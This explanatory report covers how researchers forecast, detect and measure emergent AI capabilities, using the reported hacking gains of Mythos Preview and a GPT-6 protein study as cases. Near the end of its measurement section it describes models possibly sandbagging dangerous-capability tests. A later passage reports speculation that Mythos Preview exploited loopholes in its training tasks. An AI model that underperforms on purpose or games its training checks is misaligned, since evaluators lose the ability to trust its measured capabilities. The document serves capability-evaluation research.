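### Identical models with different results

Most of the curves in this dispute plot only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small model at each size to add numbers. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

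At many sizes, the copies split into a group that had mastered the longer sums and a group that had largely failed. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. With only one copy per size, a researcher could see either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the split.

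Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so one study approximated the experiment by resetting the last attention layer and output layer of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, then continuing to train 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 copies had a score of about 25% or higher. Much of the difference between the groups came from whether the copies had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. A model three times the size learned this reliably at 10% MMLU, so chance differences between copies mattered mainly when the model and its data were barely sufficient.

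In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of emergent capabilities. Language models use components called attention heads to select which earlier tokens to draw on. An attention pattern is sparse if the head must pick a few relevant tokens from many. The researchers studied Pythia, a public family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

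In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The skill appeared abruptly and at different times in different copies, though larger models learned it earlier on average. It appeared at the same time as certain attention heads learned to attend to the right tokens.

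To check whether those patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the skill appeared into the checkpoint just before. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that the rest of the network could already almost support the skill. The method needs the later checkpoint, so it can explain a jump but not forecast one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary.

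If chance plays a similar role in larger models, a forecast should be a probability, and a developer's single large training run produces just one of a range of possible results. Training many small copies of a model could give some warning. In the addition experiment, a few copies succeeded at sizes where most still failed, so an early success in one small copy may mean that larger models can learn the skill. Developers could easily miss that success if they trained only one copy or looked only at the average score.

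### Testing warning signals on grokking

A developer would also like a warning during the large run. Researchers often test such signals on grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but performs badly on new ones for a long time before suddenly improving. Grokking suits this research because it occurs in small networks on simple tasks, so researchers can repeat the experiment many times. It differs from the jumps in the Pythia models, where performance on the training task itself rises abruptly.

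A useful signal has to appear before the improvement and not appear when no improvement is coming. Many experiments test only the first requirement. The 2026 paper *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracks a measure of how a network's error changes as its weights move. On a task called SCAN, the measure rose before accuracy did in all 11 runs where the researchers could detect its onset. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, leaving only one in which to check for false alarms.

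*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) does report false alarms. Its warning rule tracks the probabilities that a network gives to correct answers and raises an alarm when a simple model no longer describes how those probabilities are changing. In a test with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, the rule caught four of the five but also raised false alarms in six of the 12, so more than half of its alarms were false.

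Changing the threshold reduced either missed runs or false alarms but increased the other. A more sensitive version caught all five grokking runs, with false alarms in 11 of the others, while a stricter one caught two and raised three false alarms. On a separate set of runs, the original rule caught none. The signal ranked grokking runs above other runs very well in the main test (0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but good ranking does not guarantee a threshold that works on new runs.

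### How Howe scored the forecasts

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, beginning with 466 grokking runs in two domains. In one, small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In the other, simpler networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. Interventions in some runs changed the timing of the improvement by a factor of up to about 100.

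Howe defined the arrival of a skill as the moment performance first crossed a fixed level. Each forecasting rule could raise one alarm per run, and its lead time was the number of training steps between the alarm and the skill's arrival. The false-alarm rate was the share of runs without the skill in which the rule raised an alarm. Howe limited this rate to 5% and chose the thresholds using only the runs set aside for fitting.

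How to interpret an alarm in a run that lacks a skill depends on why the skill is missing. Some runs would have acquired it with more training, so an alarm there is premature but not baseless. Others had learned the wrong structure, and in later experiments Howe built runs in which the skill could not form, so alarms in those runs are false.

Several signals that looked promising failed under closer testing. The results for digit recognition include:

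| Signal | Initial result | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the network's weights | Useful warning in ordinary runs | Median lead fell to zero when interventions controlled the size of the weights |
| Several features combined | Median lead of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure | Also failed under those interventions |
| Probe of what the network represents internally | Leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, even under the interventions | Prone to false alarms where failed runs resemble successful ones |
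| Spectral probe that needs no labelled answers | Lead of 34,200 steps | Raised false alarms in fresh runs and mostly detected the intervention |

The combined forecaster failed because the interventions disrupted the features that kept false alarms down. A developer could face this problem whenever it changes its training method, because a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms under the old method might miss a new skill under the new one.

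Howe reduced the problem with an improved rule based on how grokking works. The rule required both a positive result from the internal probe and a weight size within a range that earlier research had linked to grokking. Under the interventions, it kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, about 53% of the delay before the networks generalised, and missed no cases. But thresholds fitted in one domain did not work in the other. In modular arithmetic, no rule met the 5% limit, because some runs that never succeeded showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before they improved.

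### From grokking to language models

For language models, Howe chose a skill with a known precursor. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends to the token after the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records which token came before each position. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that previous-token heads form first, and that the model's ability to learn from its context improves suddenly at the same time as induction heads appear.

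Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. Another 15 could not develop induction heads, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised an alarm when the previous-token score reached 0.10. Among the 30, this happened a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy repeated passages, or about 15% of the training run. The models learned to copy in almost the same order as their alarms came (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the model's prediction error matched the order equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the skill as the model was learning it.

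The previous-token rule raised no false alarms in the ten models trained without repetition. Howe then publicly committed to the rule before testing it on new models. The rule predicted a 300-step window in which the skill would appear. The prediction was correct for all ten models with a wider network and less repetition, and for nine of the ten trained on a different language.

In a harder test, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, so previous-token heads formed even in models that could not develop induction heads. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten of those models. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, removed all ten false alarms and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps in the models that did acquire the skill.

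The fixed 975-step delay also failed in further tests. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this ratio varied much less than the delay. For an alarm at step 5,000, the ratio would therefore predict the skill at about step 5,950, with Howe's interval running from step 5,550 to step 6,800. Forecasts based on the ratio were correct for all five runs in a new test with another learning rate.

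Howe used the combined rule where the language required it and counted no false alarms among 33 models built to lack the skill. That is a strong result for this kind of research, but a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with it, even if the 33 were a random sample. Models built by other organisations provide broader but weaker support. OLMo-2, a public model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the precursor but not the copying skill after 1 billion tokens of training, and had the skill by 21 billion. Public model families usually include only one run per configuration, so they cannot show whether the method predicts differences between runs.

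### Forecasting a skill that nobody has named

Howe does not claim the method is ready for the largest models. It needs a known precursor, and researchers have not identified one for most dangerous capabilities. Hacking probably has no single precursor like the previous-token head, because it combines reading code, finding flaws and planning. A developer could monitor several of these skills, but a model may have them all before it can combine them.

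Counting false alarms is also difficult at large scale, because a developer may train only one model of a given size and design. Howe suggests training comparison models without the data that a capability needs. This is straightforward for copying, because the experimenter can remove repetition from the data. For hacking, a developer would have to decide how much ordinary programming material to remove, and a model that could not program would be a poor comparison. None of these experiments followed a language model through reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about skills that appear at that stage.

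The methods are most useful for dangers that developers already have in mind. A developer worried about a particular skill can record a probability before training, run several small copies of the model and test its warning signals on models that should not acquire the skill. The developer can then compare even a poor forecast with the result. Because the survey that Epoch AI reviewed had asked people about a hacking benchmark, it could show that they had underestimated progress in hacking.

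If nobody has named a skill, developers have no scores to extrapolate, no precursors to watch, and no forecast that the skill's appearance could prove wrong. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers probably did not know the full range of tasks that language models could already perform. Better forecasts of known skills would not reveal the unknown ones, so developers also need to search finished models for abilities they did not think to predict.

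## Finding and sizing an unexpected gain in a finished model

### Searching for skills nobody predicted

The simplest way to find an unexpected gain is to test every finished model in many domains, including those where its developer expects no progress. This would catch gains like the one in Reasoning Gym, where training on games improved a model's algebra. But a fixed set of tests would miss gains in skills that nobody thought to test.

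Experts can search more widely for unexpected gains by trying whatever seems promising. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave outside partners an early version to test as they saw fit. One task came from unpublished machine-learning research that depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two.

Experts can also notice an achievement that a score would not show. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Seunghyun Lee, who helped write a hacking benchmark and examined some of Mythos Preview's attacks. One attack followed a plan that Lee and another specialist had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

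Impressions can mislead, however. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

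Expert time is also scarce, so some researchers have automated the search. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as code with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty, then discards the proposal if it is too similar to tasks in the archive. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

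With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including Sudoku, debugging and interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not found everything the model could do.

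Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores mostly agreed with theirs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) but were slightly too high. Agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, which is a serious weakness in a warning system because surprising new skills are most likely to appear there. Some tasks were also flawed. In one that Lu and colleagues present as a success in spatial reasoning, the object seems to be 7 units tall in the front view but 5 in the side view.

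The search is also limited to skills the scientist can propose. The subject replied in text in these experiments, so the search would not have revealed an ability to attack a network over many steps.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a more recent system, AC/DC, that evolves models and tasks together. AC/DC creates new models by combining earlier ones and new tasks by adapting earlier ones. It favours models that pass many tasks and have different skills from one another. It is more a way to produce unexpected capabilities than to audit a finished model. If a developer trains a model on tasks found by such a search, the skills those tasks require become training targets.

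### How thin testing delays detection

A search can also find a skill too late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay mathematically. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and ask how soon tests reveal that AI systems have passed a threshold, such as level 5. Testers know only the highest level of danger that their tests have demonstrated, so their estimate tends to lag behind the true level. The chance that they have not yet noticed the crossing is:

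Chance of missing it = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

The integral runs from the threshold to the true level of danger, and r(u) measures how readily the tests detect danger at level u. More sensitive tests increase the integral and make a miss less likely.

Suppose that danger rises by one level per step and that testing is equally good at every level. Sensitive tests (r = 2) detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average, and weak tests (r = 0.5) detect it 1.5 steps late. Even the weak tests have less than a 10% chance of not having detected it by the time danger reaches level 10.

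The chance of missing the crossing is much higher if nobody has written good tests for the most dangerous skills. If r drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%, for the weak tests and about 9% for the sensitive tests. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80% however good the easier tests are.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real systems. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes testers can rank dangers on a single scale, which they cannot do for a skill nobody has named. Its practical lesson is that developers need tests too hard for their current AI systems to pass. Bova and colleagues add that detection may not be enough, because people on a tight deadline may dismiss a warning as a false alarm.

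Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic report that when the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure it. Anthropic already knew from its tests on real software that the model could write exploits, but it could not say precisely how large the gain was until harder benchmarks appeared over the following weeks.

### Putting every model on one scale

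To tell whether a gain is unusually large, testers have to compare the new model with earlier ones, which often took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this problem by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their formula is:

Score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

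C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The function σ is an S-shaped logistic curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On a benchmark with a slope of 2, for example, a model that scores 50% should reach 73% after improving by half a unit. Another half unit takes it to 88%, and a third to 95%. Equal improvements add fewer points as the model has fewer questions left to get right, so raw scores can make steady progress look like a slowdown.

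Ho and his co-authors fitted a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, they set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its slope to 1 to fix the size of the units. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. The formula contains no dates, so this trend comes from the scores.

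To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time, one before a breakpoint and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when the simulated rate had not changed, it still gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations to investigate further. On real data, it found a breakpoint in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

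### Separating a gain in one domain from a general gain

The index gives each model a single number, so to find where a model is unusually strong, testers can compare its actual benchmark scores with those that the index predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

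An evaluator can convert such a gap into units of capability. Suppose a model has a general capability of 2.5 and takes a hacking test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. The formula predicts a score of 27%. If the model scores 73%, it performs like a model with a capability of 3.5, one unit above its general level. A single result might reflect a quirk of the test, but the same pattern across many hacking tests would suggest a gain specific to hacking.

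Alternatively, testers can build an index from tests in a single domain, such as hacking, and compare each new model with the trend in that domain. If a model is on the general trend but well above the hacking trend, the gain is mostly in hacking. If it is equally far above both, hacking may have improved along with everything else.

An index can also measure something other than skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the main factor behind open models' scores on a leaderboard was largely a stand-in for model size. Estimates that separated size from capability predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis more accurately. Size may therefore explain much of the gap when an unusually large model scores above a general trend.

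### How far Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend

Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To measure the trend, it used only its own models that had set a new high. With Mythos Preview included, the slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the breakpoint was placed. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With one at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but that later slope depends on only two models, announced two months apart.

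Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The company describes the slope ratio as relatively stable but acknowledges that the size of the change varied significantly with the data and the method. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much it sped up.

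Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tests. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to distinguish Mythos Preview from a somewhat weaker or stronger model. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a rise from 50% to 53% represents a gain of 0.06 units, but a rise from 95% to 98% represents 0.47, about eight times as much, so a few badly written questions can noticeably change the estimate when scores are near the top.

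Another measure of the gain is how far the model is above the earlier trend. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. A line through eight earlier Anthropic models rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. At that rate, 5.8 points takes 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's trend.

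Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size, which would fit Kearns's findings. Anthropic mainly credits advances by its human researchers. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic probably took longer to evaluate Mythos Preview than it took with other models. Since the index plots capability against time, such a delay would make the model look less far ahead than it was.

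It is unclear from later models whether the faster pace has continued. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 4.8 was also on the trend, but that Opus 5, which scored 162.1, was above it. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 161.3. Anthropic considers the two scores statistically indistinguishable and does not interpret Opus 5 as a sign of further acceleration.

### How much better Mythos Preview was at hacking

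The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on challenges in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm. The result therefore shows what the model can do against small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

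Other tests also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are the harder benchmarks that became available after the announcement.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws from a description) | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones (average steps completed, out of 32) | 16 | 22 |
| ExploitGym (working exploits in two hours, from 898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |
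| ExploitBench (flaws fully exploited, out of 41) | 0 | 21 |

The gain looks modest on the first two tests and very large on the others, partly because a full exploit requires every step to work. Anthropic's later results on ExploitBench, which divides exploitation into 16 parts, show the same effect within a single test. When the testing program prompted the models to continue after stopping early, Opus 4.8 achieved an average of 5.56 parts per attempt and Opus 5 achieved 10.14. The average less than doubled, but the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99.

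A large number of successes can also come from only a few discoveries. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of its usual defences removed. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. When Anthropic took those two out of the test, the model still outperformed its predecessors. In total, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

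Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, including most of these tests, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well models write exploits. Epoch AI considers the gain in writing exploits clear, but is unsure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was hard enough to measure the difference. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using the model to secure software, so much of the increase may have come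 from more searching.

Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The developers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI systems. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Its advantage in finding flaws may instead be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and distinguishes serious flaws from minor ones more accurately, which would still save security teams a lot of time.

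### Why five months and seven months are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that Mythos Preview's hacking skill outran its general ability, because it was seven months ahead of one trend and only five months ahead of the other. The two estimates do not support this:

| | Anthropic's general index | Epoch AI's hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | Hundreds, mostly internal | About 15 with published results |
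| **Earlier trend** | Eight Anthropic models | Models from several companies since early 2025 |
| **Distance above the trend** | 5.8 points | Reported in months |
| **Estimated lead** | About 5 months | About 7 months (3 to 13) |

The uncertainty is also much larger than the two-month difference. Five months is well within Epoch AI's interval. Anthropic gives no interval for Mythos Preview's lead, but its 95% interval for Mythos 5's score runs from 157.3 to 165.4. At 13.6 points a year, that range equals about seven months of progress.

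A lead measured in months also depends on how fast the earlier trend was rising, so if hacking skill was improving quickly, a seven-month lead could be a bigger jump than the same lead in a slower field. A fairer comparison would use the same models and the same period for both indices, and calculate an uncertainty interval for the difference between the two leads. One could also fit all the tests together and check whether Mythos Preview's hacking scores are consistently higher than expected from its general capability.

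Mythos Preview was probably at least a few months ahead of the existing trend in writing exploits, and it was also above Anthropic's general trend. Neither index shows how much of the hacking gain was specific to hacking.

The lead in exploit writing has not kept growing at the same pace. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as writing exploits. It also says Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research is in line with the expected trend.

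### What can distort the measurements

Saturated tests can hide a gain. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, an older hacking benchmark, and the model solved all of them in every attempt, so a much better model could not have scored higher. A test can also saturate below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible or badly described. Epoch AI estimated that the highest achievable score was about 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, and adjusted its index accordingly. Even so, it suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated.

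People can also confuse different versions of a model. In some disagreements about how good Mythos Preview was, people were discussing different versions of it. Some testers used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while Anthropic's partners received a considerably stronger one in April. In the AI Security Institute's first report, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

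A model's results also depend on how many tokens and how much time it is given. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Two of the older models in the comparison had been given only 10 million. For its ExploitBench tests of Opus 5, Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours so that slower, more careful attempts could finish. A developer that gives a new model more tokens or time than its predecessor may mistake the effect of the extra resources for a gain in capability. Plotting each model's results against the tokens it used, as the Institute does, makes the comparison fairer.

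A gain can also look larger than it is if tests understated the older model's ability. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that an error had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could process at once, so it tested Opus 4.6 again. Anthropic first reported a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74%. The later figure narrows the gap with Mythos Preview from 16 percentage points to 9.

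The choice of problems can make a test underestimate a model's skill. In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised those flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

Finally, a model might recognise a test of dangerous skills and deliberately do badly, and the result may look like ordinary inability. Bova and colleagues list this as one reason tests may become less sensitive as danger increases. Anthropic reported no signs of this behaviour in its automated monitoring of Opus 5, although the model showed elevated awareness that it was being tested. A capability index offers a partial check. If a model scores as the index predicts on most tests but far below the prediction on tests of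 dangerous skills, testers have reason to investigate. However, an ordinary weakness in those skills would produce the same pattern, and a model that held back on every test would appear less capable overall.

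## Checking whether the capability was really untargeted

The source of a gain cannot be inferred from its size. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill and OpenAI's account of protein design in GPT-6 both depend on the companies' unpublished training records. Outsiders can still gather evidence, but asking only whether the developer trained for a skill is too crude, because training can come very close to a skill without including it.

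### How close the training came to the skill

It helps to place a skill on a scale with four positions. The examples here are for writing exploits.

| Position | What the training contained | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained directly** | Tasks or worked examples of the skill itself | Rewards for a working exploit | The developer's training tasks, examples and reward rules |
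| **Trained on close relatives** | Tasks that share most of the same steps | Rewards for finding and repairing bugs | The same records, plus gains that follow practice on the related tasks |
| **Present incidentally** | Material about the skill in a general collection of text | Security manuals and published exploits in a web crawl | Searches of the pretraining data, and signs of the skill before any later training |
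| **Absent** | Nothing that teaches the skill | A model pretrained without any security material | An experiment that removes the material and retrains |

OpenAI has trained at least two models directly on biology, so protein skills in either would not be surprising. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, which the company trained on proteins along with information about their evolution and function. *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* covers another model, which OpenAI trained on 50 of the most common workflows in biology.

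Most of the arguments are about the second position. Repairing a bug and exploiting one both start with finding it, so a developer that rewards repairs also gives its model practice at much of what an attack requires. The attacking skill is still untargeted if the developer did not aim for it, but the developer had good reason to expect it.

The scale describes what the training contained, not what the developer intended. Protein sequences might enter the training data because a web crawler happened to collect them or because staff added a whole database. The model could learn the same things either way, but the developer aimed for the skill only in the second case.

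Few skills of a large commercial model are completely absent from its training data, and even slight exposure can be enough for later training to build on. In the tiny models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained, reinforcement learning could build on a setting that made up only 1% of the pretraining data.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's claim comes from a post of 7 April 2026, in which Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have its hacking skills. The model could still have been trained on related tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. Some retellings make a stronger claim than the original. For example, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which would also rule out many of those related tasks.

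A rival hypothesis is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on cyberattacks. There are two main arguments for this, both based on inference from public results rather than inside information.

One reason to suspect that the hacking capability was targeted is that hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well. There is an enormous variety of open-source software online to attack, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic had already built the software to train coding agents in sealed-off computers. It had also been testing its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into training tasks with little extra work.

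The other argument is based on which skills improved. Mythos Preview improved enormously in hacking, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. A larger model with more pretraining usually gets somewhat better at everything, whereas a spike in one skill usually means that a developer has built training tasks for it, as happened with mathematics and programming olympiads. On this view, the broad improvement came from pretraining, the gain in software engineering from practice on code, and the spike in hacking from practice on attacks.

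The first argument shows that Anthropic could have trained the model this way, which few people would dispute. The second is real evidence, but weaker than it looks. Part of the spike comes from all-or-nothing scoring of exploits. Models' hacking skill was also rising quickly before Mythos Preview, so a large jump needs less special explanation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked this skill since 2023, reports that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

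The kind of skill that improved is consistent with both targeted training and untargeted generalisation. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic were most concerned that the model could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and combine several of these into a complete attack. Better planning and autonomy would produce that ability, and so would training that rewarded complete attacks.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30% probability of direct training and thinks this pattern of gains is twice as likely if the model was directly trained. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to 0.30 × 2 ÷ (0.30 × 2 + 0.70), or about 46%. These numbers are illustrative, but a pattern that both accounts predict cannot settle whether direct training took place. Anthropic's denial is evidence against direct training, and its weight depends on how much the word "explicitly" leaves out of the denial.

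Another explanation falls between the two. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a post that its author, uberdavid, calls informed speculation, suggests that the skills came from an unprecedented amount of reinforcement learning on code. The post points to the many cases in Anthropic's system card in which the model found loopholes during training. In nearly all of them, the model worked out an assumption that a system's designers had made and then violated it, much as an attacker does with software. If this is right, Mythos Preview may have practised something close to hacking each time it cheated on a coding task, although nobody at Anthropic wanted it to. The idea is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it on this model.

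Three kinds of records would settle most of the dispute:

- A list of the reinforcement learning tasks, with the share that involved finding flaws, repairing them or exploiting them.
- Exploit-writing scores for versions of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. A jump that coincided with the introduction of security tasks would favour direct training.
- A second run from the same pretrained model without the security-related tasks. If most of the skill remained, general training must have been enough to produce it.

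Anthropic holds all the existing evidence. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has sections on evaluating the training environments and monitoring the training data, so Anthropic's staff have already examined some of the relevant material, though they were looking for signs of misalignment. An outside auditor could search the same records for hacking tasks without publishing the training recipe.

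Other developers could provide indirect evidence by training an open model much smaller than Mythos Preview to carry out attacks. If direct practice explains Mythos Preview's skill, the smaller model should come close to matching it. That result would show that direct training is sufficient, but not that Anthropic used it. For now, the best-supported reading is that Mythos Preview had extensive training on tasks closely related to hacking. Whether it was also trained directly on hacking remains uncertain.

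### The GPT-6 protein study

Critics ask whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 for the skill and whether the model is simply repeating designs it has seen. OpenAI tried to answer the second question in its experiments. According to HeadTopics, the researchers cut the models off from the internet and from specialised biology models, leaving them only basic coding tools. Infobae reports that an unreleased research model matched or beat specialised models on many of the 14 protein tasks.

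The laboratory tests used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2. Most involved minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The research company Onava made the proteins and checked whether they bound.

| What GPT-6.2 had to design | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional shapes of new minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders | 189 | 109 (58%) |
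| New sequences for three unpublished minibinder structures | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments from five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first row is the most ambitious test, because no existing binder served as a starting point. Of the 35 proteins that bound, 18 attached to one target, IL-17A, and only one attached to TrkA. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes, reported higher success rates. The rates are only loosely comparable, because they depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and on what they count as binding.

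In that test, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN generated the amino-acid sequences, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质* lists Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 among the specialised models that screened the candidates. The 11% success rate is therefore the result of GPT-6.2 and these models together. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, researchers could feed shapes from an older general-purpose model into the same process and compare the results.

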